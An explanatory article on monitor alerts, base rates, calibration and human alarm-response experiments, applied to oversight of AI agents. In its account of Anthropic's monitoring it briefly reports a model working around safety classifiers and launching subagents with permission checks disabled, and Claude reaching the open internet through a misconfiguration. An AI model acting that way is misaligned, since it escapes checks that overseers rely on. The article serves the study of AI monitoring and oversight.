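# Why people ignore warnings from monitoring systems, and what this means for human oversight of AI

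## What a warning tells the person who receives it

Monitoring systems check for danger where people cannot watch everything themselves. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's oxygen level drops, weather services issue tornado warnings when radar shows a storm rotating, and AI companies scan the work of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) for sabotage or misuse. Many of these systems leave a person to decide how to respond to a warning, and often that person does nothing. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have documented ignored warnings in cockpits, control rooms and hospital wards, and the same problem now matters for human oversight of AI.

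AI monitoring systems produce large numbers of warnings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published about their own monitoring. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (written records of what an agent read, wrote and did) a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people at the company then review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic also screens each action before an agent carries it out. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that this screening made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month.

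A monitor is any system, automated or AI-based, that watches an activity and sends an alert when something may be wrong. The responder is the person who receives the alert and decides what to do. How seriously a responder should take an alert depends on how the monitor produces it and how rare the danger is.

### Scores and thresholds

Monitors usually infer danger from something they can measure. A smoke detector measures particles in the air, and a monitor for AI agents estimates how suspicious a stretch of text looks. Each turns its observations into a score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally describes a monitor for agents by what part of the record it sees, how often it checks, and how it scores what it sees. In the paper's tests, a language model rates suspicion from 1 to 10,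 and the system averages several ratings and sends the case to audit if the average reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. The operator can set this threshold according to how many false positives the reviewers have time for.

Signal detection theory, a body of statistics with roots in work on radar, describes how such a device can go wrong. Dangerous cases tend to get higher scores than harmless ones. But some dangerous cases look innocent and some harmless ones look alarming, so the two ranges of scores overlap, and every case ends in one of four ways:

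| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous case** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless case** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold catches dangerous cases that scored just below it, but it also flags every harmless case in the same range. H and F therefore rise together, so the designer gets fewer misses but more false alarms.

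*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), an experimental study of automated aids, points out that the system's designer typically sets the threshold, and that the best setting depends on how probable the danger is, how harmful errors are and how valuable a correct response is.

### How often an alert is true

H and F describe the monitor, but a responder who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, which machine learning researchers call precision. It depends on H, F and the base rate p, the share of all monitored cases that are dangerous. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler derive PPV from Bayes' theorem in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, and simple counting gives the same result.

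Suppose a monitor screens N cases. Of these, pN are dangerous, and they set off pHN alerts. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and they set off (1 − p)FN alerts. Divide the true alerts by all the alerts, and N cancels:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 100 of one million agent transcripts are dangerous, so that p is 0.01%. A monitor with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 95 of the dangerous transcripts, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer who opens an alert has 95 chances in 10,094 of finding a dangerous transcript, a PPV of about 0.9%. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.01% and the hit rate stays at 95%, the false alerts drop to about 100 and the PPV rises to about 49%. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same base-rate argument about software that detects intruders in computer networks.

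These numbers are close to real ones. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic has Claude assess a conversation for harm just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. The company measured those hit rates against a more expensive classifier's verdicts, so harmful conversations that both systems miss do not lower them.

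Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use caught another model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers or launching subagents with permission checks disabled. The monitoring found this behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. This base rate, too, includes only the cases that were caught.

More serious incidents are even rarer. Four times during cybersecurity tests, Claude reached the open internet through a misconfiguration, and Anthropic searched for other cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed them all and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If a flag from the first scan counts as an alert for an incident of that kind, its positive predictive value (PPV) was on the order of one in two million. No company could have people review that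 many transcripts, which is why the second stage was automated.

A designer who wants to bring F down from 1% to 0.01% can build a monitor that separates dangerous from harmless cases better, or can raise the threshold on the monitor that already exists. Only the better monitor keeps the hit rate at 95%. Signal detection theory measures separation by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the dangerous and the harmless cases, counted in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. A hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% give 1.64 + 2.33, or 3.97. Reaching F = 0.01% at the same hit rate takes a d′ of 5.36. If the designer only moves the threshold, d′ stays at 3.97, and the million transcripts come out like this:

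| False alarm rate | Hit rate | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 60 | 100 | 37% |

An alert at the strictest setting is about forty times as likely to be true as one at the 1% setting, but the monitor misses 40 of the 100 dangerous transcripts instead of 5.

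PPV can be much lower in use than in tests, because researchers fill their test sets with dangerous cases to have something to measure. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors that decide whether an agent's user should be told about a decision the agent made. Half the samples in each test set call for an alert. In one of the better results, the language model GLM-5.3 caught 76% of the samples that called for an alert and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. On 100 samples, that makes 38 true alerts and 6 false ones, a PPV of 86%. If only one sample in 10,000 called for an alert, the same two rates would give a PPV of 0.06%.

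Pramod and colleagues guard against this. They observe that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. So they leave out F1, a popular summary score that shifts with the base rate, and report the hit rate with the false alarm rate held below 10%. Even that ceiling is high for live traffic, where 10% of 999,900 harmless transcripts would be almost 100,000 false alerts.

### Calibration and discrimination

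An on-or-off alert leaves out most of the information in the monitoring system's score. A graded alert shows how likely or how severe the danger is, so the responder can treat a 5% warning differently from a 90% one. This helps only if the stated likelihood or severity is accurate.

A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that the alerts it marks 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to score dangerous cases above harmless ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores, not their exact values. Researchers usually measure it by the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) as the alert threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect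 ranking gives 1.

Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that evaluated the agent's actions scored 0.95 at detecting harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, and 0.99 at detecting malicious instructions planted in material the agent read. Monitors that evaluated the conversation's content scored 0.52 on the planted instructions, barely better than guessing.

A monitor can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between dangerous and harmless transcripts, and vice versa. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor gives every transcript a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't rank any transcript above another. A hypothetical second monitor gives every harmless transcript 80% and every dangerous one 90%. It discriminates perfectly, but a responder who took its numbers at face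 value would think every transcript was probably dangerous.

A reliability table shows how well calibrated a monitor is by grouping cases by the probability the monitor assigned and counting how many in each group were dangerous. The table below is for an invented monitor. The middle columns use a test set of 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless transcripts, and the last two use the million transcripts from the earlier example, 100 of which were dangerous.

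| Stated probability | Dangerous, in testing | Actual share | Dangerous, in use | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 490 of 500 | 98% | 49 of 10,048 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 360 of 400 | 90% | 36 of 40,032 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 100 of 200 | 50% | 10 of 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 40 of 400 | 10% | 4 of 359,968 | 0.001% |
| 2% | 10 of 500 | 2% | 1 of 489,952 | 0.0002% |

The monitor is perfectly calibrated in testing, but in use, an alert marked 98% is true only about once in 200 times. This is because the mix of cases is different. In both settings, the monitor gives the 98% mark to 49% of dangerous transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, and its AUROC is about 0.96. But those percentages came to 490 dangerous transcripts and 10 harmless ones in testing, and they come to 49 dangerous transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones in use. A monitor calibrated where danger is common will always be overconfident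 where danger is rare, unless someone corrects it.

Anyone who knows the base rate can easily correct the stated probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the odds of danger in use, and dividing by the odds of danger in the test. This doesn't change how cases rank against each other. Here the odds were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 9,999 in use, so a stated 98%, which is 49 to 1, becomes 49 to 9,999, or about 0.5%.

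This correction can fail in practice because the harmless transcripts of real work may not resemble the harmless ones in the test. It also needs an estimate of p, which for dangerous behaviour by AI agents comes largely from the same monitors whose alerts the operator is trying to interpret.

### When a response is worth its cost

A low PPV does not by itself justify ignoring an alert. It makes sense to leave a building for a fire alarm that is probably false, because ten minutes in the car park is a minor inconvenience. In decision theory, responding is justified when qL is greater than C, where q is the probability of danger given the alert, L is the loss that a response would avoid if the danger is real, and C is the loss that responding itself causes. Equivalently, q must be greater than C/L.

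Suppose a response costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units when the alert is true. The break-even probability is then 1/50, or 2%. With the monitor whose PPV is 0.9%, answering all 10,094 alerts costs 10,094 units and saves 95 × 50, or 4,750, so the responder does better to ignore them all. With the monitor whose PPV is 49%, the same responder facing the same stakes would spend only 195 units answering all 195 alerts and still save 4,750, so ignoring them would be a bad mistake.

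Under this rule, a designer can also push PPV too high. In the table of thresholds above, the 0.1% setting has a benefit of 81 × 50 and requires 1,081 reviews, for a net gain of 2,969. The 0.01% setting has a benefit of 60 × 50 and requires 160 reviews, for a net gain of 2,840. Its alerts are five times as likely to be true, but the benefit lost through extra misses is larger than the value of the review time saved.

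Whether an alert deserves a response then depends heavily on L and C, and reasonable people will disagree about both. If L is 500 times C, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, and alerts with a PPV of 0.9% are worth answering. Someone who thinks a misbehaving AI agent could do catastrophic harm can go further and conclude that people should look into practically every alert. But reviewers' hours are limited. With 100,000 flags and 50 human reviews a week, opening one transcript means leaving a better lead unread. Part of the answer may be to respond in steps. A one-minute look is quick enough to be worthwhile at 0.9%, and it lets the reviewer pick out the few alerts that merit an hour.

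L covers only the loss that a response can still prevent, so an accurate alert may be of little use if it comes after the harm is done, such as when data has already been stolen. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues give a monitor full credit only if its first flag falls within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal.

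How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) examines a detector for agents that give in and leak information. Of the calls it flags, 24% are real leaks, which is tolerable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer. It is a bigger problem if a flag halts the agent, because the detector checks call after call and false alarms accumulate over an episode. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag if flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because flags cluster in the same episodes. Stopping at the first flag would therefore stop most episodes, so the paper recommends a stricter threshold for halting agents, set per episode.

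### Why people might not respond

Compliance means acting when the monitor raises an alert, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Wiczorek and colleagues take the distinction from Joachim Meyer, who analysed the two as separate behaviours. For a person who follows the rule above, compliance should depend on PPV, and reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases that are harmless. In the first version of the transcript example, that share is 99.9995%, but five dangerous transcripts still get through.

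The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond to alerts less often or more slowly. Dixon and colleagues describe effects ranging from slower reactions to ignoring alerts altogether. Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less because there are so many alerts, whether true or false, so hospital staff could develop it even if every alarm were real.

Automation bias is the opposite error, accepting an automated system's output without adequate checking. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the agents' influence. But it is still a reason to doubt that human approval of an AI system's proposal always reflects human judgement.

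People may ignore an alert for several reasons. They may distrust the monitor because of past false alarms, and that distrust may well last even after the monitor improves. They may be weighing, at least roughly, whether the alert is worth answering. In that case, their responses should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV) and the stakes, and should recover once they learn that the PPV has risen. Or they may be overloaded, in which case they would respond less to a long queue than to a short one even if every alert were true.

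Acting may also be bad for them personally. An engineer who halts an important job because of a false alarm gets blamed for the delay, while someone else may bear the loss from a missed danger. The same inequality applies, but with the engineer's own C and L, which can differ greatly from the organisation's.

These explanations are usually hard to tell apart in real cases. When a designer lowers a threshold, the PPV falls, false alarms pile up and the queue grows. If people then respond less often, distrust, calculation and overload explain the drop equally well. The most informative cases are those in which only one of these factors changed. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a fix. Better calibration helps a person who calculates whether to respond, but it does much less for a person who has 10,000 alerts to get through or whose manager punishes every unnecessary stop.

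## Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

Experimenters can separate the effects of false alarms, workload and distrust because they control how often alarms are true, whether participants can check them and what other tasks participants have. Most participants are students doing simulated jobs for small payments, so the results are better evidence of what makes people ignore alarms than of how often nurses or engineers would ignore them.

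The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) made false alarms a subject of study in their own right, and later experimenters cite it for the cry-wolf effect. In 1985 Robert Sorkin and David Woods took a more mathematical approach, treating the monitor and the person as a single detection system with two stages, in which the monitor's alert prompts the person to examine the evidence and decide. The monitor's threshold sets the balance of hits and false alarms at the first stage, but it also determines how many alerts the person gets and how many are true, and so how well the second stage works. A designer who chooses the best threshold for the monitor alone can therefore choose the wrong one for the pair. According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Sorkin and Woods showed that the pair may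 do better than the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

### Responding to a share of the alarms

Designers of alarm systems need to know how people respond to alarms that are only sometimes true. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms of low, medium or high urgency went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) brought the result to a wider audience.

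Matching is almost never the best policy. Suppose a person answers a share r of the alerts and cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. The average gain per alert is r(qL − C), where, as before, q is the probability of danger given the alert, L is the loss a response would avoid, and C is the loss it would cause. This gain is linear in r, so the person should answer every alert if qL is greater than C, and none if it is smaller.

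Suppose 75% of alarms are true and all mistakes are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Matching also illustrates Sorkin and Woods's point. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, with a PPV of 0.9%. A reviewer who matched would open 0.9% of the alerts and see about one dangerous transcript. At the strictest threshold, the monitor flags only 60 of the dangerous transcripts, but its PPV is 37%, so the same reviewer would see about 22 of them. Nobody has shown that people match at a PPV as low as 0.9%, and the lowest Bliss tested was 25%. But if people's response rate depends strongly on PPV, the best threshold is higher than it would otherwise be.

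In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 participants. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When a red light marked a container as faulty, they had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and points were worth money.

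The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the proportion of faulty containers, which produced positive predictive values (PPVs) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. So any difference between the groups came from the base rate and its effect on how often each light was right. Participants learned how good the alarm was in a practice block with feedback, and then saw the true figures.

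In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they were answering about 16% of alarms when the PPV (the share of alarms that were true) was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. For PPVs of 50% or less, the average response rates were close to the PPV, as matching predicts. But individuals varied widely. Of the 35 people in those conditions, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all of them. The 16 with a mixed strategy mostly answered more alarms than matching predicts, such as 66% when half were true.

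Participants could earn the most by ignoring nearly every alarm when fewer than half were true, so Manzey and colleagues conclude that the cry-wolf effect can be rational, though not safe. They think the participants who still responded to some alarms were reluctant to do nothing when one sounded. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm and nobody can check whether an alarm is true, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as pilots already must for collision-avoidance alerts.

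Bliss found far fewer people using all-or-none strategies, in which they respond to every alarm or to none, than Manzey and colleagues did. A later review by Bliss, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, suggests that the difference may depend partly on whether people could check the alarms. In Bliss's studies, at most 12% of people used an all-or-none strategy when they could check alarms, but up to 52% did when they could not.

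### When people can check

In the other three experiments, participants could open a heat image of the container to find out for certain whether the alarm was true, but they could not order chemicals while doing this. The table gives the most common response at a low and a fairly high PPV.

| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | PPV of 10% | PPV of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Not possible | Ignore | Respond |
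| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check |
| 4 | 60 | Possible, with a third task to do | Ignore | Respond |

In the second experiment, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody with a PPV of 10% or 30% ignored as many as 90% of the alarms, and only two of those 32 people ignored more than half. Because people with a PPV of 10% checked so often, they made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for people with a PPV of 90%. People with the most trustworthy alarms often responded without checking and got the false ones wrong.

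Checking reduced performance on the other task. In the three conditions with PPVs of 50% or less, participants placed about 61 correct orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Some of this checking was wasteful under the experiment's scoring system. At the rate people were earning points from orders, they gave up about one point during an eight-second check. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 10% meant a one-in-ten chance of losing two points instead of gaining two, an expected loss of 0.4 points. People with a PPV of 90% ran the same 10% risk of a mistake when they responded without checking, and many accepted it. Manzey and colleagues infer that people tolerate uncertainty less when the possible mistake is a miss, even if both mistakes lose the same number of points.

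The third experiment added a second measurement to each check, which made checking take almost twice as long and raised the points lost per check to about 1.6. People checked only slightly less, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

The fourth experiment added another job, exchanging coolant between tanks, which brought back the cry-wolf effect. At a PPV of 10%, people ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. At 30% and 50%, people still checked most alarms. At 70%, they responded to most alarms without checking.

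This is good evidence that workload matters separately from distrust, since the alarms were as accurate as before. It is harder to rule out that people calculated that checking wasn't worth the time, because a third task makes time more valuable. But at the rates people were earning points, an eight-second check in the fourth experiment meant giving up about 1.7 points, nearly the same as the longer check in the third. People kept checking in the third experiment and stopped in the fourth, which suggests that being busy has an effect of its own. The comparison is rough, and each condition had only 12 people.

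Schuler (2024) pooled earlier experiments in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* and found the same general pattern. People more often complied without checking as the share of alarms that were correct (PPV) rose, and they checked more often as the automation got worse. Schuler also ran an experiment in which people gave up some accuracy to give more attention to a second task.

Being able to check is clearly valuable, but these checks were unusually good because they took seconds and always gave the right answer. A person reviewing an AI agent's long transcript may spend an hour on it and still be unsure.

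### Lost trust or rational calculation

If false alarms make people respond less by reducing their trust, people who rate an alarm as less trustworthy should respond to it less, and differences in trust should explain the effect of the alarm's record. If people instead decide by calculating the odds, their estimate of PPV, the probability that an alarm is true, should predict their responses directly. Wiczorek and Manzey tested both explanations in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* with 56 participants. The participants' average age, sex ratio and pay match those in the first chemical-plant experiment, so they are probably the same people, and the two papers should count as one body of evidence.

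After practising, participants marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. They also estimated how many of the alarms had been true, which gave an estimated positive predictive value (PPV). Estimated PPV correlated with response rate at 0.65 and with trust at 0.30, while trust correlated with response rate at 0.35. Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether trust accounted for the link between estimated PPV and response rate, and found no significant mediation. The three correlations imply that holding trust constant lowers the standardised effect of estimated PPV only from 0.65 to about 0.60.

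This result supports calculation over trust as the explanation, with two reservations. First, the trust rating may have measured something other than confidence that an alarm was true. The rating was lowest at a PPV of 50% and rose again at 10%, where nine alarms in ten were false. Wiczorek and Manzey think people were rating how predictable the alarm was. Second, people who calculated perfectly would have answered all the alarms or none, and many did neither. At most, the result supports the claim that people respond to their estimate of PPV, often using a crude rule, and that a general feeling of trust has little effect on their response.

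They also slightly overestimated a PPV of 10% and slightly underestimated PPVs of 70% and 90%, even after 100 practice trials with feedback. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how such estimates depend on time spent with an aid and on how noticeable its errors are.

Trust looks more important in an experiment where people had to work out for themselves what an alarm meant. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. The drivers encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked car adjusting its position, and five that required them to brake or steer. One group had no collision warning, and another received warnings only for the five real dangers. The other two groups received 12 extra warnings, so only 5 of their 17 warnings (29%)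 were accurate.

One of these groups got the extra warnings at the harmless events. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms, because the driver could see what had set them off but did not need the help. The other group got the extra warnings 100 metres before or after the events, and these seemed random. Both kinds are false alarms in signal detection theory, and the two systems had the same PPV.

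Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. That comparison is not quite fair, because the unnecessary alarms came when a car was moving in front of the driver, which was also a reason to brake. Better evidence comes from four later dangers that developed slowly enough for drivers to watch, and for which both groups got an accurate warning. Drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those whose warnings had always been accurate. Drivers who had experienced random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with accurate ones and 2.5 with random ones.

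PPV alone cannot explain this, but a broader calculation might. Drivers who received unnecessary alarms, unlike those who received random ones, could learn that a warning always meant something was happening on the road and was therefore worth a look. Trust and braking changed together, but Lees and Lee did not test whether one caused the other.

With just 16 drivers per system, the experiment could detect only large effects. In the fifth dangerous situation, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the warning systems made no significant difference. Collisions were rare and about equally common in all groups. Even so, the results give designers a reason to eliminate inexplicable false alarms first. An alert that shows what triggered it may keep people responsive even when the trigger turns out to be harmless.

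### What false alarms do to silence

An alarm system also affects people when it is silent, because they have to decide whether to keep watching for themselves. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) asked students to sort items in a simulated production process with the help of an on-or-off warning. The results suggested that compliance and reliance might be two separate kinds of trust. Students also found it hard to ignore warnings, and kept responding to ones that carried no valid information until the end of the experiment.

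If people responded ideally, false alarms would only make them less likely to act when an alarm sounds (compliance), and misses would only make them less likely to assume all is well when it is silent (reliance). Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students in four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect.

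As the theory predicts, when the alarm that missed failures did sound, people responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alarm. With the alarm that gave false alarms, people took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than the 0.91 seconds that people with no alarm took to notice a failure. They usually agreed with the alarm in the end, so the cry-wolf effect here was mostly a delay while they checked.

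False alarms also reduced reliance. For the group that got false alarms, silence always meant that nothing was wrong, so they could have given the joystick their full attention. But they steered worse than people with a perfect alarm, even in trials when the alarm stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, so they may conclude that the whole device is bad. The interruptions may also have distracted them.

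Wiczorek and colleagues made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it. When 75% of the red cues were correct instead of 95%, people stopped relying on the green cues, although 90% of those were correct in both conditions. Making the green cues less accurate had no effect on compliance with the red ones. This counts against the idea that false alarms matter more only because people notice them more.

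Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear sign in their chemical-plant experiments that false alarms affected reliance on the green light, but they had not designed the experiments to test this. In the first experiment, every participant whose alarm system had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10%, 30% or 50% relied on the green light, which was right between 86% and 98% of the time. The green light was more accurate when the PPV was lower, so its accuracy could have hidden a loss of reliance caused by false alarms.

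Perceived danger may explain some of the disagreement. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students a similar search for the digit 3, but described it to half of them as cancer screening and to the rest as sorting two types of tissue. With a system prone to false alarms, the cancer group often re-checked both the alerts and the all-clears, while the tissue group re-checked both much less. The points were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the description alone. Wiczorek and Meyer think people are especially afraid of missing something, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to rely on its all-clears. They advise caution because some results did not fit their predictions.

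### When an aid is worse than none

Dixon and colleagues' participants detected failures less well with the false-alarm-prone aid than others did with no aid. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed such experiments in 2007 and put the break-even point, above which an aid helps, at about 70% correct. Wickens and Colcombe, citing that review the same year, put it at around 75%. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, later found that aids that were 85% or 96% correct improved people's performance, but one that was 60% correct did not. Those results fit a break-even point near 70%, but also one anywhere else between 60% and 85%.

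The 70% break-even point is easy to misuse because it refers to the share of all judgements that are correct, including those where the monitor raises no alert. The transcript monitor with a 1% false alarm rate is correct on about 99% of transcripts, far above 70%, but more than 99% of its alerts are false. The break-even point comes largely from experiments in which danger was common, so it gives little guidance about a monitor for rare events.

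Two aids with the same accuracy can also have opposite effects, depending on which errors they make. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while an alert watched for other aircraft on a collision course. The on-or-off alert was about 75% correct in both experiments. In the first, with 12 pilots, it produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms. In the second, with 12 other pilots, it produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group responded more slowly in some conditions, but they were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and tracked the target better.

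So false alarms can be worth having if they replace misses and most alerts are still true. About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were true, compared with 56% for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and they warn against assuming that it would hold in real systems where a much smaller share of alerts is true.

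### Graded alerts

A graded alert should help with this trade-off, because the monitor can flag doubtful cases without raising a full alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such "likelihood alarms" in 1988 with people who were also doing a tracking task. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarms did not affect tracking, but when tracking was difficult, they improved performance on the task they were meant to support. Manzey and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Wiczorek and Manzey also found that graded alarms improved decisions when people had no other information to check.

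Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit. Their graded alert showed red for a conflict and amber for a near call, or gave spoken equivalents. Pilots detected conflicts no better overall with it than with an on-or-off alert. In the first experiment, pilots using the graded alert steered slightly worse and, when steering was hard, responded to conflicts more slowly. The 1988 study had found an advantage in that same condition.

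The way the levels were divided may be part of the reason. In the second experiment, 42 of 58 on-or-off alerts were true, or 72%. With the graded system, 30 of 42 top-level alerts were true, or 71%, so the strongest warning was no more reliable than the on-or-off alert. Of the 20 middle-level alerts, 10 were true. A pilot who ignored them to save time would have missed a quarter of the 40 conflicts that the system flagged.

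The main drawback of adding alert levels is that people save effort by giving less attention to low-level alerts, some of which signal real dangers. Whether the saved effort justifies the added risk depends on the positive predictive value of each level and on the stakes, as it does for a single alert.

Even accurate graded warnings may not help much, because people use the information poorly. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports that people performed about equally well with on-or-off cues and with more informative graded ones. Three further experiments presented the aid's judgements as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, words, or words combined with positions on the screen. The aid improved performance, but in every format people still fell far short of what they could have achieved. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports the same weakness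 with a fairly sensitive aid (d′ = 3) that gave its certainty with each judgement. People combined the aid's judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people working together combined theirs.

One possible explanation is that people adjust too little. An alert should multiply the odds of danger by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, so an alarm with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% should double them. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests a model in which people become readier to see danger after an alert, but by less than they should. If people also vary their adjustment too little with the quality of the evidence, that would fit Meyer's finding that they kept responding to warnings that deserved no weight.

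Telling people how often alerts are true seems to help them learn. Schuler found that participants given this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. The advantage was probably small because participants got feedback after every trial. If only 0.9% of alerts were true, reviewers would have to open more than 100 on average to find a true one, so they would depend much more on being given an accurate figure.

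## Experiments with miscalibrated AI confidence

The alarm experiments mostly varied how often alerts were true. Another group varied how confident an AI appeared, which tests calibration more directly. An aid that is right 70% of the time can display 60%, 70% or 80% confidence with no change in its accuracy. Most participants in these experiments were online workers judging answers to quiz-like questions, and several of the supposed AIs were scripts.

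### Overstated and understated confidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. On their own, people got about 65% right. Each participant chose a city, saw the AI's choice and a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in all three groups of 42 people, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photos and a questionnaire, participants judged 30 photos without learning which answers were correct.

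The published rates imply roughly how many of the 30 answers each person changed for better or worse:

| Average confidence shown | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |

With the overconfident AI, people corrected about as many of their mistakes as with the calibrated AI, but they also gave up more correct answers. With the underconfident AI, they left more mistakes uncorrected. Misstating confidence by ten points in either direction removed around 40% of the benefit.

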